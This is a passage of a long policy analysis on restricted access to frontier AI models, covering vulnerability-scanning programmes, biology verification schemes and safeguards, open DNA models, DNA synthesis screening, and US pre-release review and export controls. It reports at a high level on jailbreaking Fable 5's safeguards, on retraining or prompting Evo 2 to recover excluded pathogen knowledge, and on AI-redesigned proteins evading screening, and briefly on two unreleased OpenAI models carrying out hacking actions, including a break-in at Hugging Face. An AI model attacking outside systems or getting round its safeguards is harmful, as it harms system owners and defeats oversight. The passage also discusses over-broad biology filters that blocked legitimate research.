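VulnCheck's stronger argument is that the work is shifting to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets open-source projects request scans and check the findings themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Of the 34 Anthropic reports that the curl project has published, it rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is one heavily audited project, so other software may well yield better results, but the 19 false alarms still took up its maintainers' time.

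Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes that rate to checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. A small operation can do that more easily than one with 38,000 candidates, and the two projects' flaws may not have been equally hard to fix. But his result suggests that a programme could get more flaws fixed by sending fewer, better reports.

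OpenAI has also said that its scanning tool, Codex Security, contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws. It did not say how many flaws the tool had found in total.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with helping to find 442 flaws that have CVE entries, and it found evidence that attackers had used two of them. That low number doesn't settle how valuable the work was, because defenders may have repaired a dangerous flaw before anyone could exploit it, or the flaw may never have interested an attacker. In an earlier count of AI-discovered flaws from all sources, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general.

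Anthropic does not claim the project has solved the problem. When it launched a wider security effort in October, it said it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Whether a head start favours defenders

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than attackers, or on better terms. The argument for it is that a flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody repairs it, so defenders who get a strong model first can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later with a similar model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. The restrictions were meant to give defenders time before then.

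The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders can use it. According to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Maintainers had patched another 532 flaws in about five and a half months, or just under 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to patch.

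The real figure could be much lower, because many of the reports were recent, repairs may speed up, and some reports may describe flaws that don't need fixing. The count also leaves out software that Glasswing partners own. Differential access probably works best for that software, since a company such as Microsoft can scan its own products, then write and distribute the repairs without waiting for a volunteer. But many of those products depend on open-source software, for which a head start of 6 to 12 months looks short. Even after a maintainer publishes a repair, users have to install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

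Another warning is the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from two to 1,670 between early September and November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. If other researchers can find the same flaws without Anthropic's help, some attackers presumably can too. Nolan (2026) raised this possibility in April, reporting in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the real risks might already exist.

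Slow patching weakens the case for differential access, but giving everyone the model at once would leave defenders with the same backlog and no head start. A better response is to spend more on repairs. Anthropic has done some of this with a $35 million fund of usage credits for patching and securing open-source software. Credits pay for use of the model, though, and there are often too few experienced people who can judge whether a patch is correct.

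Differential access also disadvantages defenders outside the programme, who must wait while the developers decide which security teams qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in the industry. Defenders in the programme keep their advantage only as long as attackers stay out of the restricted tiers.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

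An attacker who can't pass verification can try to steal the account of someone who has. To limit how long a thief can use a stolen API key, a code that programs use to log in, Anthropic's Defense Access tier currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will stop accepting API keys and will require phishing-resistant logins. Both rules already apply to the two higher tiers.

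These measures matter more as a programme grows. As an illustration, if each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing a working login to an attacker, a programme with 200 organisations would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one theft in a year. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At the same rate, 200,000 of them would lose 200 logins a year on average. A company can hope to prevent every theft in a small programme, but as the programme grows it has to assume that some attackers will get in, and try to detect them quickly.

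Strong logins do not help if the verified person cooperates with the attacker. In a case from outside AI, an American let others use his identity and top secret security clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, as Kapko (October 2026) reported in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*. The scheme had limited success, but his identity and clearance were real, and someone like him could pass a document check, a selfie and probably a background check. Requiring company-controlled devices makes it harder to lend out an account, though a person can still let someone else operate the device remotely.

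The hardest case is a qualified tester who uses their own account to attack a system without permission. Their requests may look exactly like their normal work. Anthropic's monitoring could detect an unusual target or an attempt at extortion, but to recognise an unauthorised test, a reviewer would need to know which systems the tester's employer had agreed to test that week. The employer has that information, but Anthropic generally does not. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An honest employer can enforce this rule. If the employer is dishonest too, Anthropic can rely only on its own monitoring, but some approved organisations can use the models with zero data retention.

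## Access to biological capabilities

A security team with early access to a strong model can find flaws and repair them before an attacker does, but biologists can't do the same for the human body. If someone releases a dangerous pathogen, or one escapes from a laboratory, people stay vulnerable until a vaccine or treatment reaches them, which can take many months. Giving defenders a head start therefore achieves less in biology than in cybersecurity, and one mistake about who gets access could do far more harm.

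OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an initiative in which the company pays for trusted developers to use its life-science model to build defensive tools before the next biological threat. But a new diagnostic test or vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software update.

Permission is also harder to establish in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester needs the consent of whoever owns the target, but a biologist's nearest equivalent is approval from their own institution, which may know little more about their intentions than the developer does. The purpose of the work can be just as unclear. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only the early requests might have suspected that the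 person making them wanted to poison someone.

Most legitimate users of biological capabilities are academics. Students and visiting researchers join and leave often, projects involve several countries, and few university laboratories have the security staff and company-controlled devices that Anthropic expects of a penetration-testing company. Rules copied from cybersecurity would exclude many academics.

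However, an academic post does not prove good intentions. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and a state could give an applicant a real job at a real institute. In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases are hard to judge because the research could also have had an innocent purpose.

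GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI could lead under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and other newcomers to work with dangerous materials. A check on someone's identity and motives would not reveal whether their laboratory is safe.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

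When Fable 5 launched with a broad biology filter, biologists had no programme of their own for getting past it. Anthropic developed one with the US government, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and announced in *Expanding support for scientists* in August that the first participants had enrolled. The programme gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a biotechnology company that wants to test its own network for weaknesses has to go through the cybersecurity programme as well.

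When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, only some US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The biology programme was still invite-only. IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies on AI, noted in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that Anthropic had described its vetting only at a high level and that organisations could not unlock biology by paying more. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic described the model as available to vetted organisations, without the earlier restriction to the United States. That description does not establish how many foreign laboratories have gained access.

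The programme gives scientists access to much that is unavailable in the public models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and are often the first step towards a drug. Two outside organisations tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. On three targets, they bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in a series of public design competitions. For one of those three, however, Anthropic compared them only with entries aimed at the same part of the target, and an entry aimed at a different part did about as well as the model's best design.

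Ordinary models are catching up with Mythos in biology too. On Anthropic's later test of binder design, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 (79.1%) and Mythos 5.2 (85.1%). This helps explain why the programme covers Opus models as well as Mythos.

Anthropic temporarily exempts some security teams from data retention but has announced no similar exemption for life scientists. A drug company that cannot let anyone else store data about an unpatented compound may have to wait until Anthropic's customer-hosted monitoring system is ready.

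### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI runs several programmes for biologists. The earliest, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, which only selected business customers could use at first. *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI reserved it for organisations that were working to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security and governance. The model came out of its preview period on 11 September, and eligible organisations anywhere in the world could then apply, according to *Introducing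 GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026). At that time Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to American institutions.

A third programme loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general-purpose models. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants provide proof of their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and state a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching, but the organisation may do only what its application described.

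It must also have:

- policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- controls against dishonest insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person who oversees use of the programme and watches for insider threats

If the organisation suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. The organisation must cover the cost of certain claims against OpenAI if someone breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

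These conditions address a problem that identity checks can't solve, because colleagues are better placed than OpenAI to notice someone misusing an account. They suit a drug company. A university could also meet them, but its lawyers would have to accept the liability clause, and a laboratory may need new approval if its results change the direction of its research. Independent researchers can't meet them because they have no institution, although OpenAI's cybersecurity programme does accept individuals.

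### What researchers complain about

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, but the first complaints came within hours of its launch. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash when researchers learned that the model would pass biological and chemical questions to an older one. In August, Anthropic offered academics discounted plans and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could spend the credits only on Opus-class models.

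Switching to a weaker model also raises a scientific objection, because a researcher who wants to repeat an analysis has to know which model did it. IntuitionLabs reports that Claude's apps label the answer after a fallback, but then stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A connected file or search result can trigger the switch even if the researcher typed nothing sensitive. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead, which is safer for research, and developers can record which model answered each request.

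Anthropic replied that it had known the broad filter would frustrate biologists. It said the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, and it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. OpenAI likewise acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" and says it puts safety first in dual-use cases.

That is a good defence of a temporary block, but a less convincing answer to a professional biologist months later. The August update to the biology filter left professional research restricted. According to IntuitionLabs, fallbacks of all kinds fell by about 67% on the Claude website after the update, but only 7% on the developer platform. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, and working scientists had to rely on the verification programme.

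IntuitionLabs cites a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked 94.2% of hazardous prompts. About one in 17 got through, so relaxing the safeguards for everyone would have carried some risk.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Much of the AI used in biology comes from outside these companies. Biological design models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and predict or generate new ones. Many are small enough for a university group to build, and anyone can download them. Users enter a sequence rather than a question, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has no wording to check.

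Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is one of the largest AI models trained on DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) described it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, and released the weights, code and training data. The model learns to predict the next letter in a sequence. If it assigns a much lower probability to a mutated gene than to the normal version, the mutation may be harmful, so doctors and geneticists could use it to interpret a patient's DNA. It can also write new sequences one letter at a time.

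Few biological AI models have any safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI surveyed 375 of them in 2025 and found safeguards in about 3%. Most biological models are probably harmless, so a lack of safeguards is not always a concern. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a better guide to the risk. It assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open.

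General-purpose models make these tools easier to use. Mythos 5.1 designed its binders by running open-source protein models, and made seven open biological models, including Evo 2, up to 2.5 times faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model later made more than 30 such models about four times faster on average, and that Anthropic is publishing the improved code. Academic laboratories will benefit, since Anthropic's earlier binder experiments cost up to $10,000 in computing per target. But Anthropic is restricting biology in its own models while making open tools, which it cannot restrict, cheaper for everyone. The two policies are consistent only if the open tools add little danger unless an expert or a strong general model runs them.

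### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Evo 2's developers tried to make the model safe to publish by removing viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from its training data. They then tested how well it predicted those viruses using perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Evo 2 did much worse on the excluded viruses than on the kinds of DNA it had seen, and its predictions about proteins from human viruses were close to chance.

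Researchers later tested whether someone could restore the ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related viruses it had not been trained on. It also gained some ability to recognise a worrying trait in variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, although that virus was not in the new training data. Given one variant with the trait and one without, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

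That is a weak result, and predicting a trait is far from making a working virus. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the original model contained traces of it. *GeneBreaker* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used carefully chosen inputs, without retraining, to get the larger Evo 2 to produce sequences that closely resembled known pathogens in as many as 60% of attempts. Resemblance does not show that a sequence would work, and some of the inputs already contained related material.

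Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, write that it is difficult to build guardrails without knowing how an AI system will behave. For example, excluding data on some viruses from Evo 2's training made the published model less useful for dangerous work, but did not stop a skilled person from undoing part of the protection. The exclusions also made the model less useful to people developing vaccines against the same viruses, who could benefit from a restricted-access version trained with that data.

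### Controlling the data and the tool

Anyone who wants to undo the exclusion of data from a model's training needs the missing data. In early 2026, more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. Their proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), would leave most data open and place increasingly strict conditions on the small part that could give a model dangerous abilities. Approved researchers could still work with that part, for instance on a secure computer system that prevents them from removing copies.

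Restricting access to data can do little about sequences that have been public for years, including those Black and colleagues used. It could do more about unpublished experimental results, especially measurements of how a change to a pathogen affects its behaviour. A model can learn more about what makes a pathogen dangerous from those measurements than from another unlabelled genome. Restrictions would hinder scientists who depend on open data to check each other's work, so the restricted category has to stay small.

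The other option is to control the tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) distinguishes protections built into a model, such as data exclusion, from managed access, in which the developer decides who may use the tool and how. In NTI's later work on managed access, the checks become stricter as the tool's risk rises. A harmless model can stay open, while the user of a more dangerous one might have to prove an institutional affiliation, explain the project and work on a server that keeps records.

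When the American company EvolutionaryScale released its protein model ESM3 in 2024, it published only the smallest version and kept the larger ones on its own servers. It also removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the smallest version's training data. Google DeepMind lets academics request the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. This restricts who gets a copy but not what they do with it. The company also had commercial reasons for limiting access.

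Managed access is harder for a university group, which may lack the money to run a server for years or the staff to review applications. Publishing the weights costs little and brings more citations. A shared service that hosted risky models and verified users for many laboratories would ease the burden, but a funder would have to pay for it. Until such a service exists, much depends on developers' judgement. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, suggests that researchers and institutions identify a project's risks, weigh them against its benefits and repeat the review as the work changes. He also notes that experts still disagree about how much these tools help people do harm.

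### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

To use a genetic sequence produced by an AI model, someone usually has to obtain physical DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialised companies. These companies can check orders regardless of which model produced the sequence or whether access to that model was restricted.

A company that screens its orders compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist examines the order and checks whether the customer has a good reason for it. The company can ask for more information or refuse the order. Many harmless orders also produce matches because dangerous and harmless organisms share genes. The customer's identity therefore matters, as it does in an AI access programme.

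Protein design models can make it harder for screening software to find a match, since they can produce a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern, without physically making any, and found that existing screening software missed many of them. After its developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers put their sensitive data and methods under managed access, so other scientists who want them have to apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which assesses each request.

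Screening therefore needs regular updates, as antivirus software does, and a protein unlike any known threat might still get through. The larger gap is that an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not apply to privately funded buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in US protection in September 2026. Closing that gap would protect against misuse of every model, including those that no access programme covers, and would inconvenience far fewer biologists than filtering their questions to models.

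## Government review before release in the United States

The US government has no general power to license AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to submit their strongest models for review before release. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary review was mandatory in practice.

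### How the order works

The review depends on a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it. They also had to set the classified threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials share results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, contrasts this secrecy with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. The US definition doesn't cover biological capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

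The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, knows a great deal about attacks on computers. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Under company safety frameworks, developers make the equivalent judgement about their own models.

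A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order requires protections for the developer's secrets but does not specify what should happen if officials find a serious problem.

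The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies that take part in pre-release review may face probing questions from officials about a model's design and training data, and that attackers may target the federal systems that hold the answers. If major developers decline, the government may fail to review important models.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's own partner programmes try to do. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The clearinghouse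 could help with the backlog of unpatched flaws, but the order provides no new money for it.

Finally, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause prevents officials from citing this part of the order as authority for a licensing system. It does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for ignoring the disclaimer.

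### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 five weeks before the benchmark and the framework were due. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Unlike the earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models, this request came before launch.

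On 26 June OpenAI began a preview for around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to share this view. He said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but wrote in a post quoted by teiss, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

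OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. But on one benchmark for writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model and gave this as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases, though Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government intervened.

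CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the next day: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

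OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company said US government leaders had given it a green light. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries. He called the talks a "collaborative back and forth".

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires the benchmark to be classified but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to "broadcast" everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios, 2026).

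On 4 August officials showed the framework to staff from invited companies, who could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that even these companies were essentially relying on memory. The right-hand column of the table therefore relies on anonymous sources, mainly those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August.

| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as reported |
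|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks; no clear definition of either term |
| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates models; the government gets access | Officials from several offices |
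| Security during review | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly by the developer and the government | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| Open models | No exemption | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
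| Incidents before release | Not mentioned | No process for companies to report them publicly |

One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably understand what the government means, since they build the strongest American models. A smaller company has more reason to worry, because it can't consult the threshold or the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

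Reviewing only models that are almost ready for release also leaves models unchecked earlier in development. Two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell (2026) cites in *SCOOP*. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent it. If the reported limits on employees' access apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks they do, they might help, but only during the review.

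Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds, because review before release matters more when the weights will be public and the developer can't recall them. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Axios quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. He is right that a voluntary American process can't compel a Chinese company, but that doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American developers of open models, who might agree to take part. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell.

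Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The White House appears not to have published it by early December.

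The public has also lost a source of information, CAISI's reports on models. Administration officials told CAISI, which had tested GPT-5.6, to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Later models

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after the framework was complete, but OpenAI had already slowed the launch under its own safety framework. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

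Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's "standard testing process" with the government and declined to describe it further. He did not say whether officials asked for changes, how long they had the model, or whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model.

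The government's role in choosing users has been more visible with Anthropic's restricted models. Anthropic worked with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, and the two jointly review applicants for its highest cyber tier. These arrangements resemble the order's joint selection of trusted partners, though Anthropic has not presented them as part of the framework.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

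The fullest case that government review amounts to licensing is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, then waited for approval. In Conner's view, a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes one company and presses others to join.

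Conner also worries about who holds this power. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. He argues that without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's release while letting a competitor go ahead. Conner does not claim that either has happened, but these possibilities show why it matters that outsiders can't see how officials choose trusted partners.

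Critics on the right make a similar charge. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

The White House defends the order as a way to get safe technology into use quickly without burdening companies. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises partnership with industry and rejects "picking winners and losers". Developers release new models every few months, so it is also an advantage that a voluntary process can begin without waiting for Congress and that officials can change it as models improve.

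The GPT-5.6 case partly supports the claim about speed. The public waited 13 days after the preview began, but the whole review took longer because officials had seen the model before then. The delay also hurt defenders, because most security teams could not use the model during the preview, and OpenAI considered it better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

The case for secrecy applies mainly to the benchmark. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use detailed tests of offensive ability to evaluate and improve their own systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reason to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. For GPT-5.6, officials could have published how they chose the 20 companies and what kinds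 of changes they wanted without explaining how to attack anything. Because they didn't, outsiders can't tell whether the review made the model safer. Semafor offers a milder explanation, that the government has not settled on much worth hiding. That may be right, but companies still have to decide whether to follow the process.

The claim that the process is voluntary is the weakest part of the defence. OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it. But the company said it agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected refusing to cause more trouble. The White House insists that it grants no permission, and that is true of the order, but after agreeing, OpenAI still waited for what it called a green light.

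In practice, GPT-5.6 went through something close to licensing, without the protections that a licensing law would normally include. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no fixed date for a decision and no formal way to appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. However, a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge, and so has little to take to court. Astra is weaker evidence of licensing, since OpenAI had its own reasons to delay and nobody has reported that the government chose the customers.

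### Bills that would put the powers into law

In July, the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law. It listed two proposals on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, then a discussion draft, would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

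Members of Congress have since introduced two bills that respond more directly to the summer's events. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. Conner describes this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of the problems he raises. None of the four proposals appears to have become law by early December.

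Conner would leave the president some power to restrict models. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the restrictions. He would apply the same conditions to restrictions on open models, whichever law the government used.

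Moving the work to a civilian agency would make it easier to question, but the agency would still need the NSA's expertise. CAISI is already civilian, and it tested GPT-5.6 while the White House negotiated over the launch. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's benchmark could become the foundation of a mandatory system. A civilian agency could use the NSA's tests and still publish its decisions and the general reasons for them.

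A law would also give the government more power than the order does, because developers could no longer decline the review. That is a drawback, particularly for small companies, and officials could still abuse that power. But under rules like those Conner proposes, the government would have had to disclose its restriction on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have challenged it in court.

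## Export controls on access to a model

Export controls restrict what people may send out of a country. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not legally refuse the order, whereas OpenAI could have refused when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

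### Eighteen days in June

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and supplier of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government heard about it within three days of the model's launch. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the affected customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time.

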